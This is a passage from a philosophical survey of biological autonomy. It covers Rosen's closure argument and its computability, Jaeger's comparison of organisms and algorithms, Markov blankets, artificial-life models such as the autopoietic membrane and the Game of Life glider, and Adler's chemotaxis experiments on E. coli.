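Mossio and colleagues answered Rosen by solving his equations. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language in which any function can take any other function, including itself, as its input. It can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If we write fA for "f applied to A", the maps become

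fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ.

Substituting the first equation into the third gives Φ = (fA)f. Substituting both results into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

So f must be a fixed point of the operation G, which turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). This means that G leaves f unchanged, as squaring leaves 1 unchanged. The lambda calculus contains a term, Y, that gives a fixed point for any operation, so G(YG) = YG. If f is YG, then B and Φ follow from the first and third equations. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first, and call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming".

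They present the solution only as proof that one exists, and admit that it may have no biological interest. It is emptier than that suggests, because the calculation never produces an output. To find out what f does, a computer first has to work out fA, which requires finding out what f does.

The equations also have solutions that halt. A quine is a program that prints an exact copy of its own text. Let f, Φ and B all be the same quine, one that ignores its input. It prints B when given A, f when given B, and Φ when given f, so all three equations hold and every run finishes. Nobody would call a quine alive, so the equations alone are much too weak to define life, but they are computable.

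In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) defend Rosen by insisting on his definition. They argue that Mossio and colleagues rely on computations that need not stop, and that if every computation must stop, the construction runs into the halting problem. Turing proved that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Rubin and colleagues infer that nobody can compute whether a self-referential network will close in finite time, and that this vindicates Rosen.

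Mossio and colleagues had already granted that Rosen's proof might be correct if "computable" covered only programs that always stop. They thought this restriction unreasonable, because the general theory of computation must include programs that run forever. The appeal to the halting problem also fails because Turing's theorem shows only that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. We can often tell whether a particular program stops, as we can with the quine. Similarly, even if no algorithm could pick out the closed networks from all possible networks, an algorithm might still simulate one of them.

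A better objection, from Rubin and colleagues, is that the three equations do not accurately represent Rosen's original scheme. The quine partly supports this, since Rosen surely meant more than a quine provides. His defenders would then need to say what is missing and show that the missing part is not computable. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional.

Others have argued that Rosen's loop is not computable because it is impredicative, meaning that it defines something by referring to a collection that includes that thing. "The tallest person in the room" is a harmless example. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's loop is only recursive, and that impredicative definitions can be computable. Their example is System F, an impredicative logical system that computer scientists have used to design programming languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had defended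 the argument from impredicativity, later accepted that impredicativity and non-computability are not necessarily connected.

Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, argues that enactivists should never have relied on Rosen. His maps leave out time and material, whereas enactivists think that a living system depends on both. Korbak shows that a version of the maps that includes time makes the argument invalid. We can see roughly why by adding dates:

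B at time t + 1 = f at time t, applied to A

f at time t + 1 = Φ at time t, applied to B at time t

Φ at time t + 1 = B at time t, applied to f at time t.

If each map is computable, a computer can calculate these steps one after another. The regress then becomes a sequence in time, in which the cell's current enzymes come from earlier ones, and so on back to the parent cell.

### Simulating closure and having it

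Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it, and Mossio and colleagues accept the distinction. A model in his strict sense must have efficient causes arranged like those of the system it models. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, its head, and nothing the machine does produces the head. In a simulation, the organism's efficient causes become data for the machine to work on. When one program writes another, both are text, and the processor carries out every operation. If the processor burns out, none of the programs can replace it. Mossio and colleagues therefore agree with Rosen that "life itself" is not computable in this strict sense.

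That gives enactivists most of what they wanted from Rosen without needing a theorem. A bacterium has closure because it makes its own enzymes, whether or not a computer could predict everything it does. Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues implemented a simple (M,R)-system on a computer in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, but it does not follow that the computer made any catalysts. Whether a simulated cell could be alive in some other sense depends on whether we look for closure in the hardware or in the simulated world.

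A process can also be computable without being a computation. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, use the example of the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates a steam engine. Engineers can describe its behaviour with an algorithm, but the device just moves according to its physical design. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also point out that proofs of undecidability in physics depend on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. Such proofs are about models of physical systems, so even a correct proof that Rosen's maps are not computable would leave open whether bacteria do anything a computer could not calculate.

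The distinction between simulating closure and having it still allows for machines that have it. If a robot manufactured its own processors, motors and casing, the efficient causes of those parts would be inside it, and its program would be one part of a closed system. A factory-built robot could run the same algorithm without having closure. Closure depends on how a physical system produces its parts, so it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm has it.

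Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst go further in "Enactive Autonomy in Computational Systems" (2018). They argue that a physical Turing machine can already meet two classical conditions for autonomy, operational closure and structural determinism. Structural determinism is Maturana's idea that a system's structure determines how it responds to anything that affects it. A Turing machine's head changes the tape, and the tape affects what the head does next, so the two form a loop. Villalobos and Dewhurst also suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine.

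This is a good reply to the view that computation only runs from input to output. It is less persuasive if closure requires processes that sustain each other, because a Turing machine's head and tape affect each other's states but don't keep each other in existence. A precarious Turing machine would come closer to what enactivists require, but only because of how it was built. Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle also treat the two traditions as compatible in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*. They identify five basic enactivist tenets and develop a mathematical framework that satisfies them and covers both natural and artificial systems.

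### Jaeger's comparison of organisms and algorithms

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger combines Rosen's ideas with the theory of autopoiesis in an argument about artificial intelligence. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- **Autopoiesis.** An organism makes itself, and its first goal, to stay alive, is its own. People give an algorithm its target and the computational environment in which it runs.
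- **Embodiment.** Engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can. In an organism, the symbolic aspects, such as the genetic code, and the physical aspects are inseparable.
- **Large and small worlds.** An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm exists in a small world, where someone has already defined everything.

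Jaeger says that even the most capable language model cannot set its own goals, because its designers programmed it for a task, however general. His contrast with organisms relies on the philosophical argument that self-maintenance creates norms, and comparing organisms with algorithms does not prove that it does.

The second difference may be a matter of degree. Biologists can move a gene from one species of bacterium into another and get the same protein, which is a little like running a program on a different computer. But the gene still needs a working cell to read it, and that cell makes its own reading machinery, which no ordinary computer does.

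Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence. He thinks researchers can formalize reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but not common sense, setting one's own goals, handling ambiguity or finding new ways to represent knowledge. He concludes that general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from current methods, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, they will do so in a biological laboratory.

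However, Jaeger also accepts that algorithms can mimic what organisms do, sometimes better than people can. A program might handle ambiguous requests very well while having nothing at stake. Its success would count against his prediction but would not make it an agent by his standards. The large improvements in AI systems since 2023 are therefore much more relevant to his prediction than to his comparison of organisms with algorithms.

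### Finding out what is relevant

When someone hears a crash in the kitchen at night, hardly any of the countless facts about the house help explain the noise. She has to settle on a few before she can start drawing inferences. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this process of turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one "relevance realization". They think that every organism does it, even bacteria, and that no algorithm can capture it completely.

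In Jaeger and colleagues' account, relevance depends on an organism's goals, its abilities, and the opportunities its surroundings offer, each of which changes the others. Organisms also trade off opposing strategies against each other and switch between them, as an animal might between feeding where it is and searching elsewhere. They compare this to natural selection, since nothing is relevant in every situation, just as no trait is fit in every environment. They argue that the process is not algorithmic because its elements define and construct one another.

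Mutual dependence does not make a process uncomputable, as the dispute about Rosen's loop showed. Nor does a resemblance to natural selection, since programmers routinely simulate evolving populations. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that a simulated population meets only what its programmer's rules allow, while organisms run into things nobody listed in advance.

This reply is more serious, but it depends on whether the list is of the program's possible inputs or of the things those inputs can represent. The designers of a digital camera fix the possible patterns of pixels, but not what people will photograph. A bacterium's receptors, too, can enter only certain states. A program that receives pictures from a camera has a small world of *symbols*, but it may still have to deal with a large world through them. Jaeger denies that putting an algorithm in a robot would make a difference, because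 the correlations the algorithm finds have no meaning for it beyond its data. This claim about intrinsic intentionality does not show that the robot would be bad at picking out what matters.

Jaeger and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on computability. They argue that nothing can be relevant *to* a system unless something is good or bad for it, and that only a precarious system has the motivation this requires. On this understanding of relevance, a program that is not precarious lacks relevance realization however well it selects information, so a performance test could not reveal this limitation.

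The case against algorithmic agents thus combines claims that need very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Kind of claim | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen's three equations have computable solutions | Theorem | An error in the proof |
| No program can decide, for every program, whether it stops | Theorem | An error in the proof |
| Only a computation that stops counts as a simulation | Rosen's definition | Nothing, but others may define the word differently |
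| A system is an organism if and only if it is closed to efficient causation | A definition in practice, although Rubin and colleagues call it Rosen's central theorem | A closed system that is clearly not alive, or an organism that is not closed |
| Algorithms exist in small worlds | Definition | Nothing, but it may not fit machines with sensors |
| Only a precarious system has motivation of its own | Philosophical premise | A convincing case of something that has concerns but is not precarious |
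| Current methods will not produce general intelligence | Prediction about performance | A system with the abilities on Jaeger's list |

### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to describe what organisms do in the language of statistical inference. His free energy principle starts from the fact that anything that lasts stays within a limited range of states. A fish, for instance, is nearly always in water. Friston argues that such a system behaves as if it were keeping down a quantity called free energy,

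F = −ln p(s) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)].

Here s is the system's sensory state, η is the state of its surroundings, and q(η) is the estimate of η that we attribute to the system. The first term measures how surprising the sensory state is, given what usually happens to such a system. A fish on land, for example, has a very surprising sensory state. The second term, D, measures how far the estimate is from the best one available given s. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. A system can reduce F by improving its estimate or by acting to change what it senses.

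To apply the principle, we have to separate the system from its surroundings. Friston uses a Markov blanket for this, which is a set of states b such that

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b),

where μ stands for the states inside. Suppose a woman in a windowless room has just read an outdoor thermometer and has no other news of the weather. Once we know the reading, the actual temperature tells us nothing more about what she believes the temperature to be. The reading screens her belief off from the weather. Friston divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. A bacterium's receptors and flagella would be examples.

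Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and their co-authors argued in "The Markov Blankets of Life" (2018) that the Markov blanket formalism captures biological autonomy. A blanket gives the inside of a system some independence without cutting it off, and the system's actions help to maintain the blanket. That sounds much like an enactive system, which is closed in its organization but open to its surroundings. Blankets can also nest, as cells do within an animal, and can extend beyond the skin. Because even two pendulum clocks that synchronize through a shared beam have blankets, Kirchhoff and his co-authors also required an autonomous system to be able to infer the consequences of its future actions.

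In 2022, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer answered that writers on the free energy principle had misread the theory of autopoiesis, partly by conflating Markov blankets with the processes by which an operationally closed system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A stone's surface, for example, works much like a blanket, because the air can warm the inside only by warming the surface, but the stone does nothing to make that surface. The equation for a blanket describes which states carry information about which others. It doesn't describe what produced the blanket or whether the inside depends on it for survival.

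Di Paolo and colleagues also object that the principle, as usually formulated, assumes a fixed set of variables and a steady pattern of probabilities over them. Enactivists think that organisms change the variables and the laws of their own behaviour as they develop and learn. Even feeding makes it hard to keep the variables fixed, since a sugar molecule outside a bacterium may later become part of its membrane. Friston's supporters can reply that the variables may stand for concentrations instead of particular molecules, and that the probabilities need only be steady for a while. This reply works better for a bacterium that isn't feeding than for a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly.

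The philosopher Kathryn Nave criticizes the principle at book length in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). López-Díaz and Gershenson cite her argument that such mathematics cannot by itself identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. They add that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit the same kind of description as organisms.

These objections show that having a Markov blanket is not enough for autonomy, which Kirchhoff and his co-authors had partly conceded. Adding the ability to anticipate the consequences of actions is not enough either, because a chess program does that without maintaining anything. But describing a system with blankets can be useful even if it doesn't explain what makes the system an agent. Rubin and colleagues think the free energy principle applies more naturally to how organisms deal with their surroundings than to how they produce themselves.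 López-Díaz and Gershenson treat blankets as modelling tools, to use once we have other grounds for thinking that a system regenerates itself.

### What remains of the claim that life is not computable

Rubin and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the claim that life is non-computable. It could mean that no algorithm can generate an organism's behaviour, that no finite formal system can describe an organism completely, or that treating an organism as a symbol processor does not explain its cognition or agency. They attribute the first two claims mainly to Rosen and the third to Maturana, Varela and later enactivists.

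Their example for the stronger claims is protein folding. A cell needs folded enzymes to maintain its organization, and enzymes fold properly only within that organization. They argue that nobody can deduce a protein's final shape from its sequence and the physics of folding alone. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, does not match laboratory structures perfectly, and it needed a large database of them to work. This is weak evidence, because imperfect predictions do not show that perfect ones are impossible, and needing data to find a good algorithm does not mean that none exists.

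The third claim revives the disagreement about norms between enactivists and Maturana's followers. It does not depend on a limit on computation, since perfectly predicting a bacterium's behaviour by computer would not settle that disagreement.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use ideas from both traditions and call their account "computationally enactivist". They start from a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, a successor to Rosen's, that represents how a cell fabricates and assembles its components. They then add time, because the structures that channel a cell's processes wear out and get replaced at different rates. They describe this with a network of probabilities that changes with the system's context and history, which avoids the fixed pattern that Di Paolo and colleagues object to. They also delete relations from the full diagram to obtain weaker kinds of organization, some of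 which might exist in chemical or artificial systems.

They do not claim that intrinsic purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine. They also do not think a diagram can show that a real system has the organization it depicts. Researchers have to test that by intervening, for example by removing a component and seeing whether the rest of the system rebuilds it.

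## Computer simulations of minimal self-maintaining systems

Removing a component from a bacterium to see whether the rest rebuilds it is slow and difficult. In a computer program it takes one instruction, and the programmer can know every rule by which the parts interact. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, considered building systems in this way a real innovation in science. Physicists had mainly tested their theories by prediction, whereas researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems to study life, test competing claims by building systems meant to support them.

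### A membrane on a grid

Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific definitions of life list either the molecules living things contain or the things they typically do, such as grow and reproduce. In *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974) instead defined life by its organization, and wrote a program to show that organization in a system much simpler than a cell.

The program's universe is a flat grid. Each position is empty or holds one particle, which can be a unit of substrate (S), a catalyst (K) or a link (L). The particles move at random and take part in three reactions:

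K + 2S → K + L

L + L → L–L

L → 2S

In the first reaction, a catalyst turns two neighbouring units of substrate into one link. It can do this once per step, each time leaving a hole that more substrate can move into. In the second reaction, links bond to each other. Each link can have up to two bonds, so links form chains, and a chain can close on itself. Bonded links stay where they are. Substrate can pass through a single layer of them, but catalysts and free links cannot. A chain that closes around a catalyst therefore traps the catalyst and the links it makes, while substrate keeps coming in.

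The third reaction is disintegration, which can happen to any link at any step. If each link disintegrates with probability p per step, a membrane of n links loses np of them per step on average. A membrane needs about ten links to enclose any space, so with p = 0.01 the smallest one breaks about every ten steps, and one twice as long breaks twice as often. A free link from inside may then drift into the gap and bond with the loose ends. Varela, Maturana and Uribe report that lasting structures form only if p is below about 0.01, because repair depends on random movement and is too slow at higher values of p.

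They also imagine stopping every process at a moment when the membrane is closed. All the particles would keep their positions, but the result would be a kind of crystal, not an autopoietic system. The three reactions do not guarantee autopoiesis either, since the same particles can form an open chain that does nothing to produce itself.

The paper ends with a test for whether a system is autopoietic. Among other requirements, the system must produce all its components, including those of its boundary. The catalyst is an awkward case because nothing in the model produces it. The test exempts components that are permanently needed to produce others, but von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, thinks this kind of exemption contradicts the circularity at the core of the definition. Barry McMullin, von Kamp's thesis supervisor, had also concluded in *Some Remarks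 on Autocatalysis and Autopoiesis* that even this model does not seem properly autopoietic, although its designers intended it as the standard example.

### The missing rule

McMullin tried to rebuild the model from its published description. In a 1997 report, he lists significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results. Varela let him see some old FORTRAN IV source code, which contained a rule that no description of the model had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) call this rule chain-based bond inhibition and say it is critical to the autopoietic behaviour.

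Von Kamp explains that the rule prevents two links from bonding if either is next to a link that already has two bonds. Without the rule, free links inside the membrane tend to bond with each other, and because bonded links cannot move, few are left to drift into a gap in the membrane. The rule lets loose links build up inside. Another report by McMullin (1997) describes the new program, which keeps only the general features of the 1974 algorithm. McMullin and Varela say that in this version closed cells form spontaneously and persist.

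The 1974 paper correctly listed specific reactions, bonding, mobility and decay as properties the components needed, but the published rules did not keep the links mobile. The episode shows why it is worth turning a theory like this into a program. A verbal description of a self-repairing membrane can sound complete even when it lacks a rule without which the program would not work. The episode also shows that a program supports a theory only if other people can run it, which McMullin and Varela gave as a reason for publishing complete software.

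Rebuilding the model did not settle whether a cell with a hole in its membrane is still autopoietic. If it isn't, the cell dies whenever a link disintegrates, and a new cell begins when the gap closes. If it is, a system can be autopoietic while its boundary is temporarily incomplete. The particles behave the same way under both interpretations, so someone has to decide how much disruption the definition allows.

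Von Kamp gave the cells in his extended version flexible membranes, autocatalysis and a way of dividing. He concludes that these cells are autopoietic and the original ones are not, but he thinks autopoiesis is not enough for a high degree of autonomy. A more recent model, in *Emergence of autopoietic vesicles able to grow, repair and reproduce* (2023), starts from scattered particles. Some clump into curved sheets and then closed vesicles, a few of which trap a catalyst. In a second simulation, a ready-made vesicle near a source of raw material grows, repairs itself and reproduces. The programmer designed the raw material to be able to cross the membrane.

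### The glider

Beer chose something simpler still. In the Game of Life, every cell of a grid is on or off, and each has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that these rules carry across the grid:

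```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
```

After four steps, the glider's original pattern reappears one cell higher and one cell to the right. None of the five cells that were on at the start has stayed on throughout, so the glider, like an organism, lasts while its components change.

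Beer's *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) began to work out the comparison, and Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, present the glider's whole organization. They treat each application of the rules to a cell and its neighbours as a process, which turns the cell on, turns it off or leaves it unchanged. The result of one process helps determine which processes can happen around it at the next step. A glider has two shapes, each of which can point in four directions and be mirrored, so it can take sixteen forms. Beer and colleagues find 352 processes across these forms, connected by 5,912 dependencies. Of these processes, 32 depend on others, but no others depend on them. They involve cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves, and Beer and colleagues compare them to waste.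 The other 320 form a closed network, in which every process depends on others and others depend on it.

This gives "operational closure" a definite meaning for at least one system, and anyone can check the network link by link. It also allows Beer to calculate what a glider can survive. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides all possible disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those that do not, and maps how the glider reacts to each one it survives. Beer did this by applying the rules to every pattern that could surround a glider. He later showed that the same map follows from the network of processes.

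The 2024 calculation covers a region of 78 cells, which is large enough for a glider in any of its forms, the ring of cells around it and a second ring outside that. The second ring matters because the glider moves into cells that were part of its surroundings, and cells further out help to determine what state those will be in. The region has 2^78 possible arrangements, which fall into three groups:

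| Arrangement | Number |
|---|---|
| A glider in the middle that survives the next step | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A glider in the middle that the next step destroys | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No glider in the middle | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

Only about one in 786 of the arrangements that contain a glider let it survive even one step. This count weights crowded and empty surroundings equally, so in practice gliders survive much more often if the grid is mostly empty.

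### Different for the observer, the same for the glider

Three cases that can be worked out by hand show how the glider's domain differs from an observer's. Each begins with the same glider and one stray "on" cell nearby:

```
before:    A          B          C
           . . .      . . .      . O .
           . . .      . . .      . . .
           O O O      O O O      O O O
           . . O      . . O      . . O
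           . O .      . O .      . O .
           . . .      . . .      . . .
           . O .      O . .      . . .
```

after:     . O .      . O .      O . O
           . O O      . O O      . O O
           O . O      O . O      O . O
```

In A and B, the stray cell has no neighbours that are on, so it turns off. It adds one to the neighbour count of each cell it touches, but this doesn't change whether any of them is on at the next step, so the glider becomes exactly what it would have become in empty space. An observer can tell A, B and an empty grid apart, but all three have the same effect on a glider in this state. In C, the stray cell raises the counts of two cells from two to three, turning on cells that would have stayed off. It also raises another cell's count from three to four, so that cell stays off when it would have come on, and the resulting pattern is not a glider.

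A and B therefore satisfy f_s(x) = f_s(y), the condition for two events to belong to the same class for a system in state s. Beer and colleagues find that all the surroundings a glider can survive fall into six such classes, each triggering a different change of form or position. Those six classes are the glider's niche in Maturana's sense, while the environment contains every arrangement an observer can tell apart. The distinction can be calculated for the glider, and two people who do so correctly will get the same answer, though it can look like a matter of perspective when the example is a tick or a bee. Defining the niche as the system's own way of grouping events is therefore consistent and can be made exact, but the calculation does not show that the glider is aware of six kinds of thing.

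The glider also does nothing to stay alive. The second ring can contain cells that will lead to the glider's destruction, but the glider cannot respond to them until their effects reach it. Beer and colleagues contrast this with Di Paolo's idea that an adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limits of its viability. A glider has such limits but cannot detect them, so if it is autopoietic, it illustrates Di Paolo's claim that autopoiesis does not include adaptivity.

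Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, charts both how a glider changes its environment and how the environment changes it, using universes small enough to work through completely. The two charts constrain each other, and together they yield every possible "life" a glider can have in its universe. Because neither chart alone determines what happens, this is structural coupling in the literal sense.

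Beer is cautious about calling the glider autopoietic. He describes it as a toy model, and in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) he calls it a model of "minimal persistent individuals", which is a weaker claim. Beer and colleagues also concede that their results depend partly on an observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, even for one step. Allowing it to fall apart and immediately re-form would change the limits of its viability. The hole in the 1974 membrane requires the same decision about whether a temporary disruption counts as destruction.

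The glider is a weaker example of a system that produces its own boundary than of one whose processes depend on each other. Its edge consists of cells that are off, as does the empty grid beyond. The glider's processes do keep its edge cells off, but those cells would also be off in an empty grid. The links in the 1974 membrane, by contrast, differ from everything outside it.

### Metabolism that steers

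Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo modelled something closer to adaptivity in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010). Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. Earlier models of swimming bacteria usually left out metabolism and gave the cell a sensor for some chemical and a rule connecting the sensor to its movement. In this model, metabolism takes the place of the sensor. Its reactions use up resources from the surroundings, and their products affect how often the cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The cell's movement in turn determines which resources its metabolism gets.

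A cell that instead followed the fixed rule "tumble less when the sugar receptor becomes more active" would swim towards any chemical that fits the receptor, even one with no food value. It would keep pursuing sugar when it already had plenty of another food, ignore any food for which it had no receptor and, without a separate sensor, swim into substances that block its metabolism. The metabolism-based cell does better in each case without separate rules, because its swimming responds to anything that speeds up or slows down its metabolism, even a substance it has never met. A useless chemical doesn't change its metabolism and so doesn't attract it.

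Beer and colleagues point to earlier work showing that an agent with a fixed sensor can stay viable by responding to something that merely accompanies what it needs, although such behaviour may be more fragile. The chemotaxis model shows what a cell gains when its own condition guides its movement. It also shows that the kind of bacterium Barandiaran and colleagues use to illustrate agency is coherent and would not need a complicated mechanism.

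The model is relevant to an objection that Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands (2025) raise in *Strange (mental) machines* against the enactivist claim that an adaptive organism evaluates its interactions. If an evaluation is a change in the organism's structure, they ask what evaluates that change, and so on without end. If the process is blind from the start, they ask whether it still gives us any reason to talk about a mind. In the simulated cell, a slower reaction makes tumbling more or less likely without anything inspecting the metabolism, so there is no regress. That answers the first question but makes the second more pressing. Enactivists can say that this sensitivity to its own condition *is* the cell's evaluation, but rerunning the simulation will not persuade Maturana's followers that they are right.

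Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues propose calling a property "proto-cognitive" if it enables a self-sustaining system to behave intelligently without requiring life or a mind, and they give patterns in the Game of Life as an example. They reserve "cognitive" for organisms, and they take no position on whether simple organisms experience anything. Their terms let researchers study gliders and chemical droplets alongside bacteria without claiming that all of them have minds. But it is still an open question whether organisms have goals of their own and gliders do not.

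Other recent work tries to extend the theory to richer systems. Beer and colleagues warn that their method does not carry over easily to continuous space, where processes are no longer separate and countable. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) develops a theory of autopoiesis for Euclidean as well as cellular automata. *Closing the Loop* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2024, revised 2025) adds symbols to self-production. It examines how an organism's symbols, such as its genes, help build the machinery that interprets them. The glider and the 1974 cell lack this ability because they follow fixed rules and cannot alter how those rules apply.

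### Whether a simulated cell has anything at stake

If the membrane in the 1974 program loses a link, most people would say that this isn't bad for the simulated cell in the way that running out of sugar is supposed to be bad for a bacterium. A contributor to The Observer's *Notes from the Editor* writes that virtual life can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot. Von Kamp quotes a more careful version of this argument from Howard Pattee, who says that a realization of a system literally replaces it, while a simulation only stands for it, and that making a simulation more lifelike does not turn it into a realization.

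Defenders of the simulated cell can draw a good reply from the 1974 paper. A virtual fire lacks heat because heat is a physical property, but different materials can realize the same organization. Varela, Maturana and Uribe say that we can replace physical space with any other kind of space and still have "the autonomous self-maintenance of a unity". If a bacterium's norms come from its organization, and the simulated cell has the same organization, then the simulated cell ought to have the same sort of norms. An enactivist who answers that the cell is made of the wrong material has abandoned the idea that organization is what counts.

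Maturana and Varela ruled out part of this reply in advance. In a passage von Kamp quotes, they say that autopoiesis *in the physical space* makes a system living, so a simulated cell could be autopoietic without being alive. This settles how to use the word "living", but it does not explain why a system would have to exist in physical space for anything to be good or bad for it.

A better answer is that the simulated cell does not have the same organization as a bacterium. One difference is that the model leaves out energy. Von Kamp reports a criticism by Ruiz-Mirazo and others that most artificial chemistries disregard thermodynamics. In the 1974 model, a catalyst can keep making links as long as it has substrate, and nothing has to drive the reaction. A bacterium has to keep capturing energy and using it to do work. Enactivists who think precariousness depends on this can say the model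 leaves out part of what they mean by it.

The other difference is what does the producing. As with the programs that solve Rosen's equations, the processor carries out every operation, so the symbol for a catalyst does not make the symbol for a link. Relations of production hold only between the particles the program represents, not between the parts of the computer that store them.

The computer's memory survives when the simulated cell falls apart, but this is no objection, because atoms also survive when a bacterium dies. Beer and colleagues say that a system can have limits of its own only if it emerges from some underlying material to which it can decay, and both the simulated cell and the bacterium meet this condition. The relevant question is whether the system's parts produce its later parts.

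An engineer could build a glider whose parts at one moment physically cause its parts at the next. She could run the Game of Life on a grid of small circuits, one for each cell, and wire each circuit to its eight neighbours so that it switched itself on or off without a central processor. The glider would then be a physical pattern of charge. But it is hard to believe that this wiring would make the glider's destruction bad for it. Enactivists can point out that the glider would not be adaptive and would do nothing to maintain the power supply it depends on. These are good reasons to deny that it is an agent. They are weaker reasons to deny that its destruction would be bad for it, since enactivists hold that whatever a precarious system needs in order to last is a norm for that system. If they reply that only a system that captures its own energy can have norms, they move back towards Jonas's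 view that concern begins with metabolism.

In another passage von Kamp quotes, Pattee argues that neither evidence nor logic can decide whether a computer can realize life, because the answer depends on how much abstraction we accept. If we leave enough of the material aspects of life out of its definition, a living computer is possible by definition. The same is true of having something at stake, which limits what improvements to the 1974 program could prove. A programmer could add energy, metabolism and chemotaxis to the simulated cell one at a time. Each addition would remove one difference between the cell and a bacterium, but someone who thinks a system must physically produce itself to have anything to lose would have no reason to change her mind.

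## Experiments with bacteria, chemical compartments and robots

A programmer who gives a simulated cell a metabolism and a way of moving must also decide how the two affect each other. In real bacteria, this relationship has evolved, and biologists can find out what it is. If sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium feeds on it, one might expect the bacterium to ignore a sugar it cannot use.

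### Sugar that attracts without feeding

Until the late 1960s, a popular explanation of chemotaxis was that bacteria sense the energy they get from a chemical, not the chemical itself. Julius Adler tested this in 1969 with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut. He filled a thin glass tube with a solution of one chemical, pushed it into a suspension of swimming bacteria and waited an hour. He then washed the outside of the tube, spread its contents on a plate and counted the colonies that had grown by the next day. Lecuit reproduces several of Adler's results in *Cellular Motility*, a lecture on how cells find their way.

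At the most effective concentrations, glucose drew about 187,000 bacteria into the tube, and the amino acid serine about 194,000. Glycerol drew no more bacteria than a tube without attractant, although *E. coli* can live on glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy. Pyruvate did not attract the bacteria either, which is more surprising because *E. coli* converts serine into pyruvate when feeding on it. Bacteria that were sensing what they gained from serine should have responded to pyruvate too. The pyruvate had not disabled them, since they still swam towards other attractants when it was present.

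Adler also tested the opposite case with two mutant strains that could not metabolize the sugar galactose. One had mutations in all three genes for the enzymes needed, and the other lacked these genes. Both swam strongly towards galactose. Adler had purified the sugar, so traces of glucose are unlikely to explain the result. He concluded that the bacteria have "chemoreceptors", which detect a chemical without metabolizing it.

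A 1972 experiment described in the same lecture followed single cells of *E. coli*, which swims in fairly straight runs separated by brief tumbles. One cell made 26 runs in half a minute. When the researchers added serine evenly to the liquid, the runs became much longer, as they do when a cell approaches an attractant, even though no direction was better than any other.

The claim that a bacterium values sugar because it feeds on it could be meant to explain what makes the bacterium swim towards sugar or why sugar is good for it. The first explanation is wrong for the chemicals Adler tested on *E. coli*, because being food was neither necessary nor sufficient for a chemical to attract the bacteria. Adler's results don't refute the second. An enactivist can say that a mutant that swims towards galactose but gets nothing from it is making a mistake by the standard of its own needs.

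But the mutant's needs do not explain why it swims towards galactose. The obvious explanation is that galactose fed its ancestors, which is the kind of reason Millikan appeals to. Barandiaran and colleagues specified a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, so Adler's results also make *E. coli* a poor example of agency by their standard. Veloz (2025) goes further in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* and holds that self-maintenance and learning about causes are inseparable in bacterial chemotaxis. Adler's mutants suggest otherwise, since they detect galactose well even though it does nothing to maintain them.

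### Bacteria that monitor their own metabolism

Other bacteria fit the enactivist view much better. Poole, Smith and Armitage (1993), in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, compared the amino acid alanine with a close chemical relative, 2-aminoisobutyrate. Both enter the cell by the same transport system, but *Rhodobacter* metabolizes only alanine, and it swam only towards alanine. *E. coli* can barely metabolize 2-aminoisobutyrate either, but it still swims towards it.

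Biologists have studied this kind of chemotaxis most systematically in *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* presents a simulation and lists three findings about this species, each the opposite of what researchers using Adler's approach found in *E. coli*.

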